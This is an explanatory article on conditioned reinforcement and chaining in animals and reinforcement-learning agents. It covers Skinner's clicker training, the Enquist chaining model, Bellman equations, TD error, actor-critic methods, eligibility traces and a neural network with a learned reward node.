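# Conditioned reinforcement in learning agents: how learned rewards link actions into long sequences

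## What conditioned reinforcement is and the terms it needs

Conditioned reinforcement is a learning process in which a signal with no value of its own comes to act as a reward because it has regularly come before one. In the usual example, a trainer clicks a small metal noisemaker, gives a dog a piece of food, and repeats this many times. Eventually the dog finds the click itself rewarding and will learn a trick whose only result is the click. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* (Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda, 2016) uses this example to introduce the broader claim that the same process may be enough to explain how most non-human animals come to behave as efficiently as they do, including when they perform long sequences of actions.

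The food in this example is a primary reward, meaning a reward that the environment gives or that is built into the agent, and that needs no learning to be rewarding. The click is a conditioned reinforcer, meaning a signal that has become rewarding because it predicted a primary reward or another conditioned reinforcer. A hand signal that regularly comes before the click can therefore become rewarding too, and the dog may end up working for something several steps removed from food.

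*Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* (2022) defines a reinforcer as an event that changes how often an animal makes a response when the event depends on that response. The American behaviourist B. F. Skinner tested whether a click could become a reinforcer for rats in the 1930s. He sounded the click with food, then stopped the food and let a lever produce the click alone, and the rats learned to press the lever. Pfaller-Sadovsky, Hurtado-Parrado and colleagues (2020) point out in *What's in a Click?* that every click without food in this design is also a step towards extinction, the fading of learned value or behaviour once the primary reward stops. The click was therefore losing its value while the rats worked for it.

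According to Skinner's *How to Teach Animals*, a 1951 article for general readers, a reward must arrive almost together with the behaviour, and a delay of even one second destroys much of its effect. Trainers can't deliver food that fast, but they can sound a toy "cricket". In Skinner's method, the trainer first tosses a dog small pieces of food, no more than once or twice a minute, and then starts sounding the cricket before each piece. Once the dog turns to the feeding spot as soon as it hears the cricket, the trainer can use the sound to reinforce chosen movements: first any step towards a cupboard, then bringing its nose close to the handle, then touching it. Skinner estimated that a beginner would need about five minutes.

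The click's practical benefit is less certain. Pfaller-Sadovsky and colleagues found 34 studies of such training in homes, stables and similar places, and could pool six of them. The pooled effect was medium (0.77 on an index with a maximum of 1), but the comparison was with a period of no training, so it cannot separate the effect of the click from that of the food. Gilchrist, Gunter and colleagues (2021) compared methods in *The click is not the trick*, in which three groups of thirty dogs learned to sit and stay for increasingly long periods. Dogs that got food alone reached a significantly higher standard than dogs that heard a word and then got food. Perhaps food can reach a sitting dog so quickly that a signal has little delay to bridge. The case for conditioned reinforcers is stronger where the delay is long and the agent must take several actions before getting food.

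### Three actions and one biscuit

Suppose the biscuits are in the kitchen cupboard and the dog is in the hall. To get one, the dog has to walk to the cupboard, pull a rope that opens the door, and take it. At each point it could do other things, such as bark, scratch, or lie down, but none of these other actions leads to food.

Suppose the dog learns by a simple rule. It keeps a number for every action in every situation, and after each attempt it moves that number towards the reward that came immediately afterwards. A biscuit counts as 1 and everything else as 0. The number for "take the biscuit" rises towards 1, since a biscuit follows at once. The number for "pull the rope" stays at 0, because pulling the rope is followed by the sight of an open cupboard, which is not food. Lying down also has a 0. So the dog eats promptly whenever it finds the cupboard open, but in front of a closed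 cupboard it pulls the rope only by chance. After a thousand biscuits it pulls no more readily than after the first. The number for walking to the cupboard also stays at 0. Enquist and colleagues find that, for a sequence of any length, an immediate-reward rule learns the correct last action but gives every earlier correct action the same value as the mistakes.

A small artificial neural network showed this failure in a task that needed at most two moves. Ward (2016), in *A Threshold-based Scheme for Reinforcement Learning in Neural Networks*, trained it to move a target to the centre of a three-by-three grid, one cell at a time and never diagonally, with a reward only when the target reached the centre. After 116,816 presentations of the grid, the network had learned the right move from the four cells that share an edge with the centre. It never learned the right moves from the four corners,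 which are two moves from the centre, and it spent much of its training stuck there.

The dog can learn to pull the rope once the open cupboard becomes rewarding, which happens because it has regularly come before a biscuit, just as the click came before food. Pulling the rope at the closed cupboard then reliably leads to something good, so the closed cupboard becomes rewarding too, and the dog learns to walk to it. The dog has now learned a chain, which is a sequence of actions in which the result of each action rewards that action and prompts the next. For example, the open cupboard rewards the pull and is also the cue for taking a biscuit. The number of actions between the start of a chain and the primary reward is the chain depth, here three.

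### Return, value and credit

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents learning from reward. In this field, a state is the situation the agent is in, such as being in the hall, at the closed cupboard or at the open cupboard. An action is what the agent does in a state. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It might include "always pull the rope at the closed cupboard."

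The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment on. Most accounts make later rewards count for less, by means of a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1 by which a reward is multiplied for every step it lies in the future. If the agent acts at time *t* and the rewards that follow are *r* with the matching time attached, the discounted return is

$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k\, r_{t+1+k}$$

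The sign Σ means adding up the terms for *k* = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The next reward therefore counts in full, the second is multiplied by γ and the third by γ².

With γ = 0.9, a dog that makes no mistakes has these figures:

| State | Correct action | Reward straight after it | Return from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | Walk to the cupboard | 0 | 0.81 |
| Closed cupboard | Pull the rope | 0 | 0.90 |
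| Open cupboard | Take a biscuit | 1 | 1.00 |

The immediate-reward learner uses only the third column, where the first two actions appear worthless. It would need the information in the fourth column. Discounting is only one way to penalize long routes. Enquist and colleagues, for instance, add up later rewards without a discount and give neutral states a small negative reward for the time and energy an animal spends in them.

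A value function gives the expected return, either from each state (V) or from each action in a state (Q). The return is an expectation because the world may be unpredictable and because the return depends on what the agent does next. If a dog pulls the rope on only half its visits and otherwise wanders off without food, the value of the closed cupboard is 0.45 instead of 0.90, and the value of the hall drops to about 0.41, even though the kitchen hasn't changed. Values therefore depend on the agent's policy as well as on the state. For the same dog, the Q value of pulling the rope is still 0.90, and that of wandering off is 0.

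*Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), a textbook that uses the same symbols, lists confusing reward with value as its first practical pitfall. Reward is what the agent receives now, and value is a forecast of the reward to come. A conditioned reinforcer is hard to classify as either, because a forecast of reward reinforces behavior as a reward would. The dog gets no reward from the open cupboard until it eats, but it learns from reaching the cupboard much as it would learn from food.

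Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions helped produce a later reward. Every action in the table was necessary, which makes the problem look easier than it is. Suppose the dog also barked in the hall before it set off. The biscuit came after both the barking and the walking, so the dog cannot tell from that one success which of them helped.

### Where the idea came from

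Skinner started from Ivan Pavlov's work on conditioned reflexes and introduced the word "chaining" for the way conditioned reinforcers join single actions into sequences that end in a primary reward. His 1951 article describes an example, though he did not analyse it there in these terms. A pigeon pecks a playing card, say the three of diamonds, and the experimenter at once uncovers four cards with the names of the suits. If the pigeon pecks DIAMONDS, the cricket sounds and food follows. If it pecks a wrong name, the lights go out for half a minute. Uncovering the names is both the result of the first peck and the cue for the second, the same structure as in the cupboard door example. Skinner also reported that pigeons, chickens, cats and small dogs had learned to play tunes of four or five notes on a toy piano. Longer tunes made the procedure too complicated for a casual experimenter, and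 he attributed the limit to the trainer's skill as much as the animal's.

*Reinforcement Learning*, a historical article by Barto (2019), dates two neural-network versions of reinforcement to 1954. Wesley Clark and Belmont Farley simulated one on a digital computer, and the other was an analog network in Marvin Minsky's doctoral dissertation. By 1961 Minsky was writing about what he called the credit-assignment problem, which is how to divide credit among the vast number of decisions in a chess game when the program receives only the final result. He argued that giving each of a million decisions an equal share works only when the decisions hardly depend on one another, and that machines of that kind are weak problem-solvers. He cited a program by R. M. Friedberg that tried to write other programs by giving credit to single instructions whenever the whole program worked. On very simple tasks,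 it took roughly a thousand times longer than blind chance.

One of Minsky's remedies was secondary reinforcement. He sketched a learning machine with an extra unit that records which outside signals tend to come before reward, then issues a reward itself when one of them appears. If the unit can also learn from the rewards it has issued, the machine could in principle handle chains of subproblems without a trainer. Minsky warned that a unit learning from its own output creates a positive feedback loop that must be stabilised, and that the machine's values might drift until they no longer served any useful purpose. He also wondered whether the difficulty of keeping such a loop stable explained why experimenters found chaining so hard to demonstrate in lower animals.

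Meanwhile, psychologists were losing interest in conditioned reinforcement. Enquist and colleagues attribute this to the decline of behaviourism, and note that the mathematical models of the 1970s and 1980s, which still form the core of animal learning theory, left conditioned reinforcement out. The best known, the Rescorla–Wagner rule, has the same form as the rule under which the dog kept lying in front of a closed cupboard. A theorist who thinks that rule covers all associative learning will naturally conclude that associative learning cannot produce long sequences, and will look for a more sophisticated mechanism when an animal performs one. Enquist and colleagues think this is how associative learning got its poor reputation.

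The idea lasted better among people who had to train animals or machines. *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo* (2022) traces it from Skinner through Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals outside the laboratory, to Karen Pryor, who made "clicker training" popular. In computing, Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton told Communications of the ACM that Harry Klopf was dissatisfied because machine learning had turned into pattern recognition and neglected agents that learn. He persuaded the US Air Force to fund a research programme at the University of Massachusetts, which produced much of modern reinforcement learning. The publisher's description of Sutton's *Reinforcement Learning*, an early collection of papers, suggests that the whole field could be seen as reverse engineering of operant conditioning and secondary reinforcement. This is overstated, since the field also draws heavily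 on optimisation theory, but the similarities are real.

"Secondary reinforcement" is the older name for conditioned reinforcement, and many authors use the two terms interchangeably. Ward, for example, writes "Conditioned (Secondary) Reinforcement". For long chains "conditioned" is the safer word, because it refers to how a signal became rewarding and doesn't limit the number of steps. "Secondary" may suggest that a chain can have only two steps, a primary reward and one signal before it. In the kitchen example, the open cupboard would be secondary, but the closed cupboard, which gets its worth from the open one, would have to be tertiary, and so on back to the hall.

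In principle, a chain's depth has no limit, since each new conditioned reinforcer can create another one before it. But Skinner's animals managed only four or five notes, and Minsky doubted that a machine could build long chains safely without an extra stabilising device, so it is unclear how far a learned reward can lead an agent towards a distant goal. An agent deep in a chain is working for a learned proxy reward, which is its own estimate of worth, used in place of a primary reward that has not yet arrived. While the estimate is accurate, pursuing it is equivalent to pursuing the goal. But if the cupboard is empty one day, the dog will still walk to the kitchen and pull the rope, which raises the question of whether it was pursuing the food or the learned reward.

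## How reward value moves backwards along a chain of actions

For the dog to learn the whole route from the hall, some of the biscuit's value has to reach the open cupboard, then the closed cupboard, then the hall. Enquist and colleagues built a model of this process, called chaining, from two learning rules and a rule for choosing actions. It builds on the immediate-reward rule.

### A rule for single actions

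An agent in state *S* chooses behaviour *B* and finds itself in a new state *S′*. Every state has a primary reinforcement value *u*, which the model treats as genetically fixed. It is positive for eating, negative for injury and slightly negative, at −*c*, for neutral states. The agent also keeps an estimate *v* of what it gains by choosing *B* in *S*, and it corrects this estimate after every experience:

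$$\Delta v_{S\to B} = \alpha_v\,(u_{S'} - v_{S\to B})$$

Δ means "change in", and the learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the gap between reward and estimate that the agent closes each time. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a reward of 1, *v* goes from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. If the same action only sometimes brings a biscuit, *v* fluctuates around the average reward, as long as the learning rate is low enough that one outcome doesn't outweigh the earlier ones.

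The dog never learned to pull the rope under this rule. Every action except the last leads to a state worth −*c*, so right and wrong actions end up with the same estimate.

The agent also needs a way of turning estimates into behaviour. If it always took the action with the highest estimate, it would never discover that a low estimate was wrong. Enquist and colleagues use the softmax rule, which gives every action some chance and gives better-rated actions a larger one:

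$$\Pr(S\to B) = \frac{e^{\beta v_{S\to B}}}{\sum_{B'} e^{\beta v_{S\to B'}}}$$

The parameter β controls exploration. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at very high β it nearly always takes the best-rated action. If β = 2 and the agent has two actions, with estimates of 1 and 0, it picks the better one about 88% of the time. With 39 alternatives estimated at 0, this drops to about 16%, because the small chances of picking each alternative add up.

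### Adding a learned value for states

Chaining gives each state a learned value *w*, its conditioned reinforcement value, in addition to the primary value *u*. The agent then learns by two rules:

$$\Delta v_{S\to B} = \alpha_v\,(u_{S'} + w_{S'} - v_{S\to B})$$

$$\Delta w_S = \alpha_w\,(u_{S'} + w_{S'} - w_S)$$

Both rules move an estimate towards the total value of the next state, which is its primary value plus its learned value. The action estimate *v* can therefore rise even when the next state has no primary value, if that state has come to predict reward. The state estimate *w* rises in the same way, which lets the state reinforce whatever action leads to it.

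*Social learning through associative processes* (Lind, Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2019) uses the same equations and relates them to two familiar kinds of learning. The rule for *w* is Pavlovian because it depends only on which state follows which, not on what the animal did. The rule for *v* is instrumental because it credits a particular response. Suppose the dog sits at the closed cupboard while its owner pulls the rope, and the dog then gets the biscuit. Over several such visits the closed cupboard gains value for the dog, but the action that gains value there is sitting, because the dog was sitting when the door opened.

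In reinforcement learning terms, *w* estimates the state value V and *v* estimates the action value Q. Both include only the rewards that come after the current state, not the primary value *u* of that state. The moment of eating therefore has *u* = 1 but *w* = 0 if nothing good follows it.

### Three steps worked by hand

In this example, a chain of three states, S0, S1 and S2, leads to a goal with a reward of 1. Neutral states have a reward of 0, both learning rates are 0.5, all estimates start at 0, and the agent makes no mistakes. The trial ends at the goal, so the goal's *w* stays at 0.

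On the first trial, the agent finds nothing of value when it moves from S0 to S1 or from S1 to S2, so *w* stays at 0 for both S0 and S1. When it moves from S2 to the goal, it receives 1 after predicting 0, and *w* for S2 rises by half the difference, to 0.5. On the second trial, *w* for S1 rises by half of S2's 0.5, to 0.25. On the third, *w* for S0 rises by half of S1's 0.25, to 0.125.

| After trial | w for S0 | w for S1 | w for S2 |
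|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | 0.6875 | 0.9375 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.8125 | 0.96875 |

Value moves back one state per trial because the agent updates S0 when it reaches S1, before it has learned anything new about S1 on that trial. With enough trials, all three state values approach 1. The *v* estimates for the correct actions equal the state values in this example because the agent never errs, so each state leads to the same results as the correct action in that state.

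A lower learning rate slows the process more for early states than for late ones. After *n* trials without errors, the value of a state *k* actions from the goal equals the probability of getting at least *k* heads in *n* tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. With a learning rate of 0.1, S2 passes half its final value on trial 7, and S0 does so on trial 27. A real learner needs far longer because it must first find the goal by chance.

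### The condition that correct values satisfy

Enquist and colleagues also reach their equations from the opposite direction, by asking what values an agent ought to have. Suppose a task is certain to end. Let *w*\* be the reward that the agent can expect after leaving state *S*, given its way of choosing actions:

$$w^*_S = E_S\left(u_{S'} + u_{S''} + \cdots + u_{S_{\text{end}}}\right)$$

The symbol E means an average over all the ways in which events might unfold. Now separate the next state from everything after it:

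$$w^*_S = E_S(u_{S'}) + E_S\left(u_{S''} + \cdots + u_{S_{\text{end}}}\right)$$

The last part is the reward to expect after *S′*, which by definition is *w*\* for *S′*. Let *P* be the probability of going from *S* to *S′*. Weighting each possible next state by this probability gives

$$w^*_S = \sum_{S'} P_{S,S'}\,(u_{S'} + w^*_{S'})$$

This is a Bellman equation. It replaces a question about the whole future with a comparison between neighbouring states. In the worked chain, it requires S2 to be worth 1, S1 to be worth as much as S2, and S0 as much as S1, so all three must equal 1. After trial 3, S0 is valued at 0.125 and S1 at 0.5, so the equation does not yet hold and the agent has more to learn.

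Requiring the task to end ensures that the equation has only one solution. Otherwise, if two states led only to each other and neither contained a reward, any value shared by both states would satisfy the equation. A discount factor below 1 also removes this problem, since 0 is the only number equal to a fraction of itself.

Averaging the rule for *w* over possible next states gives its expected change on a visit to *S*:

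$$E(\Delta w_S) = \alpha_w\left(\sum_{S'} P_{S,S'}\,(u_{S'} + w_{S'}) - w_S\right)$$

The expected change is zero exactly when the learned values satisfy the Bellman equation. Until then, each visit moves *w*, on average, towards the value on the right-hand side of that equation.

Dynamic programming methods solve Bellman equations by calculation, which requires a full description of the environment, including the probability of every transition. With that description of the worked chain, a program could start at the goal and compute all three values in a single backward pass. A chaining agent has no such description, so it uses the state that actually came next instead of an average over possible next states, and its current estimate of that state's value instead of the true value. In this sense, chaining is approximate dynamic programming, carried out through experience during an animal's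 life.

### When the values settle

Values depend on the policy, so the correct values are lower for an agent that keeps exploring than for one that always chooses the right action. Suppose each state in the worked chain offers one wrong action, which ends the trial without reward, and the agent uses softmax with β = 2. If the values settle, they settle at about 0.61 for S0, 0.75 for S1 and 0.88 for S2, and the agent reaches the goal on about 61% of trials. It still fails often after learning the right action in every state, because softmax keeps exploring and one wrong action in the three steps ends the trial. Enquist and colleagues accordingly describe chaining as optimal within the limits that exploration sets.

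Their argument that *v* and *w* come close to their true values requires learning rates small enough for repeated experiences to average out. The agent must also be able to tell its states apart, and its choice rule must favour actions with higher estimates. Lind and colleagues describe this convergence as provable under these conditions.

Machine learning researchers call the same pair of rules QV-learning and have been more cautious about it. Marco Wiering proposed it in 2005. Twenty years later, Daley, Nagarajan and colleagues knew of no published proof that it converges, and they supplied one in *An Analysis of Action-Value Temporal-Difference Methods That Learn State Values* (2025) for an agent with a fixed policy and a discount factor γ below 1. Each full round of expected updates multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so the state and action values improve together, without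 the state values having to become accurate first. For the estimates to settle completely, the learning rate must also shrink over time. The proof does not cover an agent that changes its policy as it learns, as the dog does, and Daley and colleagues left that case open. The chaining model also has no discount factor, so the proof does not carry over to it directly.

They also tested whether it helps to keep state values as well as action values, as QV-learning does. The comparison method, Expected Sarsa, keeps only action values and averages them to estimate a state's value. In an artificial environment with four states, QV-learning made faster early progress, and its advantage grew as the number of available actions rose from 2 to 18. Expected Sarsa has to sample every action to get a good average, whereas a state value needs only a few visits to the state. However, QV-learning's estimates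 were noisier, and Expected Sarsa would have become more accurate with longer training. The agents acted at random throughout, so the experiment measured how well they predicted reward, not how well they learned to obtain it. Still, it suggests that a separate state value is most useful to an animal with many possible actions and little time.

### Waiting for a larger reward

Enquist and colleagues tested the model on self-control, which many researchers consider beyond associative learning. In their simulated task, the agent can take a reward of 1 immediately, or wait, enter an intermediate state and then take a reward of 5. Neutral states have a reward value of −0.2. In every state, the agent can also leave and start again. Both learning rates are 0.1 and β is 2.

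An immediate-reward learner would never come to prefer waiting, since taking the small reward brings 1 and waiting brings −0.2. The chaining agent starts out in much the same way. If it has learned exactly those two values, softmax makes it take the small reward about eleven times as often as it waits. Occasionally it waits by chance and then, also by chance, takes the large reward. Each time it does, the intermediate state gains value. Once that state's *w* passes 1.2, arriving there is worth more than the small reward, even after subtracting the 0.2 lost by waiting. Leaving aside rewards from later attempts, three large rewards without a mistake in between would be enough, taking *w* from 0 to 0.5, 0.95 and then 1.36. Waiting then gains value too.

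In the run that Enquist and colleagues show, the agent prefers the small reward at first but eventually learns to wait most of the time. It takes the reward of 1 early on because it hasn't yet learned that a reward of 5 is available. Impatience doesn't explain this early preference, because the model has no discount factor.

This is one representative simulation of a two-action sequence, with a large reward five times the size of the small one. It shows that a simple learning rule can produce self-control, which refutes the claim that associative learning cannot do so in principle. It is weaker evidence about how real animals learn to wait. Enquist and colleagues describe two ways their agent could fail. It might not be able to tell states where waiting is better from states where acting is better, or it might never experience the benefit of waiting. They suggest that evolution can help with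 the second problem. For example, a cheetah that has spotted prey may have an inborn tendency to wait, which makes it more likely to learn that waiting works.

The same reasoning offers another explanation for why self-control correlates across species with absolute brain size but not with relative brain size. Enquist and colleagues point out that larger animals also tend to live longer and therefore have more time to learn long sequences. This explanation fits the correlation, but others would too, and the simulation cannot show which is correct.

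### The temporal-difference error

In reinforcement learning, the bracket in the rule for *w* is called the temporal-difference error, or TD error. It is the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state:

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$$

If γ = 1 and *u* and *w* replace *r* and V, this expression is identical to the bracketed term in the chaining model. Bista gives the corresponding learning rule, TD(0), which adds αδ to the value of the state the agent has just left.

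Updating one estimate towards another is called bootstrapping. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, explains that this can work, even though it resembles the blind leading the blind, because the later prediction is combined with the reward the agent has just received and so tends to be slightly more accurate than the earlier one. Bootstrapping also saves memory, because a TD learner only has to remember the most recent state and prediction, while an agent that waited for the actual outcome would have to remember all of them until the reward came.

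The TD errors in the worked chain show this process at each step:

| Trial | Error on leaving S0 | Error on leaving S1 | Error on leaving S2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

At first, only the reward produces an error. As S2 comes to predict the reward, the error at the goal shrinks and errors appear earlier in the chain. Barto compares this pattern to the activity of dopamine neurons. Once every prediction is correct, all the errors are zero and learning stops.

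### An actor and a critic

The TD error can train behaviour as well as predictions. Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, used two neuron-like elements to balance a pole hinged to a cart by pushing the cart. The only feedback the system received was a failure signal when the pole fell too far or the cart hit the end of its track. By then it had made many pushes, and the signal did not show which ones had caused the failure.

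One element, now usually called the critic, learned to predict the outcome. The other, the actor, chose the pushes. After every push, the critic compared its new prediction with its old one and passed the resulting TD error to the actor. A push that left the pole in a more promising position therefore received credit at once, before any failure. Barto explains that the critic lets the actor learn from immediate feedback alone while improving its long-term results.

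If the actor keeps a separate preference *p* for each action in each state, its learning rule is

$$\Delta p_{S\to B} = \zeta\,\delta_t$$

where ζ is the actor's learning rate and the change applies only to the action that the actor has just taken. A positive error strengthens that action, a negative error weakens it, and an error of zero leaves it alone.

The actor-critic differs slightly from chaining, in which the agent compares each outcome with the *v* of the action itself. Suppose the closed cupboard has a learned value of 0.5, and the dog barks there and gets nothing. In the chaining model, barking had an estimated value of 0 and brought 0, so the estimate doesn't change. In the actor-critic, the dog was in a state worth 0.5, so the TD error is −0.5 and barking becomes less likely. Both agents come to favour pulling the rope, but the actor-critic also learns directly from outcomes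 that are worse than the state's learned value.

### Which next action counts

SARSA and Q-learning store only action values, with no separate state value. Both move Q for the last action towards the reward plus the discounted Q of an action in the next state. SARSA uses the action that the agent actually takes there, and Q-learning uses the one with the highest estimate, whether or not the agent takes it. For the dog that pulls the rope on only half its visits to the closed cupboard, with γ = 0.9, Q-learning values the walk from the hall at 0.81, as if the dog would always pull from then on. SARSA values it at about 0.41 on average, which is what the dog actually gets. Chaining resembles SARSA here because *w* reflects what usually happens after a state, including mistakes. According to Bista, SARSA often behaves more cautiously in risky places because its estimates include the effects of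 its own exploratory actions. Q-learning can learn the best policy while following a worse one, provided that it keeps trying every action and its learning rate falls suitably over time.

Q-learning's best-case forecasts are hard to combine with a separate state value. Daley and colleagues proved that QVMAX, a variant meant to combine them, does not in general settle at the best policy's values. Its state-value rule adds a best-case forecast to the reward from whatever action the agent took, even a bad one. Their corrected version removed this bias but learned no faster than ordinary Q-learning.

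### Carrying credit back several steps at once

Value need not travel one state per trial. An eligibility trace is a fading record of how recently the agent visited each state. Bista gives the standard form, in which every trace shrinks by a factor γλ at each step and the trace of the current state then rises by 1:

$$e_t(s) = \gamma\lambda\, e_{t-1}(s) + \mathbf{1}\{S_t = s\}$$

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta_t\, e_t(s)$$

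The term in bold equals 1 for the agent's current state and 0 for every other state. The parameter λ, from 0 to 1, sets how slowly the traces fade. A single TD error now changes the value of every recently visited state, in proportion to that state's trace.

In the worked chain, suppose λ = 0.5. When the agent first reaches the goal, the traces are 0.25 for S0, 0.5 for S1 and 1 for S2. The TD error is 1 and the learning rate is still 0.5, so the values after one trial are 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. Without traces, S0 took three trials to reach 0.125. With λ = 1 and no discount, the values of all three states would rise to 0.5 in the first trial. With λ = 0, the method reduces to TD(0).

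The drawback is that credit becomes less selective. If the dog keeps traces for its actions too, the first biscuit also rewards any barking in the hall. Bista describes the general trade-off between complete returns, which give unbiased but noisy estimates, and bootstrapped targets, which are less noisy but include any error in the current values. A λ between 0 and 1 mixes the two.

With traces at λ = 1, an agent can learn the early actions of a short sequence from the final reward, without any intermediate state acting as a reward, so success on such a sequence doesn't show that the agent learned through conditioned reinforcement. A better test is Skinner's, in which an animal has to learn a new action whose only result is the learned signal.

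### Target, difference and payment

An agent can use a learned value in three ways, with different consequences when the value is wrong. In the chaining model, the learned value is part of a *target*, the figure towards which another estimate moves. In the sum *u* + *w*, *w* stands in for rewards that the agent has not yet received, so no reward is counted twice. This is why the value of every state in the worked chain approaches 1 and none goes higher. However, if the value of one state is too high, the error will spread to the values of the states before it.

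The actor learns from the TD error, which uses the difference between the learned values of one state and the next, so it gets no credit merely for being in a good state. In the worked chain, the three errors on any trial add up to 1 minus the value that S0 had when the trial began. Passing through more high-value states wouldn't increase this total. The next state's value is a forecast of future reward, and the current state's value is a baseline. The slides *Being Actor-Critic* quote Sutton and Barto's textbook on this distinction. Sutton and Barto don't count a method as actor-critic if it waits for the full return and uses a learned value only as a baseline. Their reason is that only bootstrapping introduces bias and makes the result depend on how good the value estimates are.

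The last use of the learned value is as extra reward, which the agent adds to the environment's reward before trying to maximise the total. With all three states in the worked chain valued at 1, the agent would receive 1 each for reaching S1, S2 and the goal. The return from S0 would be 3, although the environment gives a reward of only 1. A longer route through ten such states would give a higher return than the short one, and an agent that could revisit states might get more reward by circling between them than by reaching the goal. The agent can therefore learn the wrong behaviour even when all the values are accurate.

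## Networks that build an internal reward signal

In the chaining model, each state has a stored value *w* that the agent looks up when it arrives. A neural network doesn't store these values, so it has to compute each one from its inputs. Ward tried this with the network that had never learned to bring a target in from the corners of a three-by-three grid. He added an output, the reward node, and called the new scheme Threshold Assignment of Rewards.

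### An extra output for reward

The network has nine inputs (one for each cell of the grid), 12 hidden nodes, and four motor outputs for up, down, left and right. Every output is a number between 0 and 1, and a motor node is active when its output is above 0.5. The target moves only if exactly one motor node is active. Since four nodes can form 16 patterns, an untrained network has a 1 in 16 chance of making any particular move. The reward node outputs the network's estimate of how good the current cell is and has no effect on the target.

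Let *R* be the reward value of the cell that the target has just entered. At the goal, *R* is 1. Everywhere else, it is the reward node's own output for that cell. The move counts as rewarded if *R* exceeds a threshold θ of about 0.8. Each motor node *m*, whose output before the move was *a*, then gets a training target *d*:

$$d_m(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } R(t+1) > \theta \text{ and } a_m(t) > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if } R(t+1) > \theta \text{ and } a_m(t) \le 0.5 \\ \text{a random number from 0.45 to 0.55} & \text{if } R(t+1) \le \theta \end{cases}$$

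After a rewarded move, the network learns a stronger version of the pattern it just produced. After an unrewarded move, its targets are set randomly just above or just below 0.5, so it will probably produce a different pattern the next time it encounters the same cell. The network therefore explores only where its current behaviour fails, whereas an agent using softmax never stops exploring.

The reward node has its own target:

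$$d_{\text{reward}}(t) = \begin{cases} \gamma\, R(t+1) & \text{if } R(t+1) > \theta \\ 0 & \text{if } R(t+1) \le \theta \end{cases}$$

Backpropagation, the standard method for training layered networks, then adjusts the connections to bring the outputs for the previous cell closer to these targets. The network has to store only one earlier step and needs no eligibility traces.

The discount factor γ is 0.95. If the network happens to move the target from the top middle cell down to the centre, which is the goal, it strengthens that move and trains the reward node towards 0.95 for the top middle cell. After enough repetitions, the node's output for that cell passes 0.8. Moving the target there from the top left corner then counts as a reward, although it brings no primary reward, and the network trains the reward node towards about 0.90 for the corner.

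### The grid and the maze

With the reward node, the network learned the correct moves from all eight outer cells, including the corners, in 110,324 presentations of the grid. This was slightly fewer than it had needed without the node to learn the moves from only the four cells next to the centre.

In a second task, Ward placed the goal in the top middle cell and always started the target in the left-hand cell of the middle row. On an open grid these cells are two moves apart, but an invisible barrier forced a four-move route through the centre, the right-hand cell and the top right corner. The network learned this route in 80,184 presentations. The reward node came to respond to the three cells along the way, starting with the one nearest the goal. The longer route probably took fewer presentations because the target always started in the same place, so the network had to learn the correct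 move for only four cells.

Ward then replaced backpropagation with a simpler rule that changes each connection according to whether the nodes at its two ends were active and whether a reward followed. This version learned the maze in 18,212 presentations, so the reward node can work without backpropagation.

The learned behaviour also faded when Ward removed the reward, and eventually became random. This follows from the update rules. Once the cell next to the old goal no longer leads to anything rewarding, the reward node's target for that cell drops to 0. The cells before it then lose their learned rewards one by one, back along the chain.

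### Why the learned signal needs discounting

A network that can reward itself might keep doing so without ever reaching the goal. Ward warned that an agent fixated on a proxy reward would become "stuck", repeating its previous behaviour. Discounting prevents this.

Suppose an agent moves back and forth between cells A and B and never receives a primary reward. If γ = 1, any shared value satisfies the Bellman equation, but if γ is below 1, only zero does, as with the two unrewarded states in the chaining model. The same is true of a loop of any length, because a trip around *n* states multiplies the value by γⁿ. *Value-Refined Modal Fixed-Point Semantics with Certified Choice and Public Share-Alike Certificates* (2026) gives the smallest case, a single state that leads only to itself at zero cost. Without discounting, every real number solves its Bellman equation.

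In Ward's scheme, a false value would disappear quickly. Suppose the reward node gives 0.95 for both A and B, perhaps because the goal used to be nearby, and each update takes the node's output all the way to its training value. Each move updates the value of the cell the target has just left. The first four moves lower A to 0.90, B to 0.86, A to 0.81 and B to 0.77. On the fifth move, the target enters B, whose value is now below the threshold of 0.8, so the network stops strengthening the move and starts trying others. A real network takes longer because each update changes the output only part of the way. With γ = 1, both values would stay at 0.95 and every move between A and B would strengthen the habit.

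More training would not help the undiscounted agent. *Regular Policies in Abstract Dynamic Programming* (2016) analyses a state that the agent can either leave or loop back to. If looping carries no penalty, many values satisfy the Bellman equation, and value iteration, which repeatedly recalculates the values, stays at any of these values if it starts there. If looping carries a penalty, only one finite value satisfies the equation. A small penalty for every step, such as the negative reward for neutral states in the model by Enquist and colleagues, can therefore also stop a loop from sustaining itself.

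Another solution is to fix values at zero in any group of states that the agent can never leave and where it can never succeed. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (2024) studies tasks written as logical formulas, some of which contain such groups. It proves that setting every state in them to zero leaves the true value function as the only solution, even when γ is 1. Unlike discounting, this method requires knowing which states these are, and an agent that learns by trial and error usually doesn't.

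### Detours and missing comparisons

Discounting removes false rewards that no primary reward supports, but the network can still learn a bad route to a real reward. This is because it treats any move into a cell above the threshold as rewarded, even if the move takes the target further from the goal.

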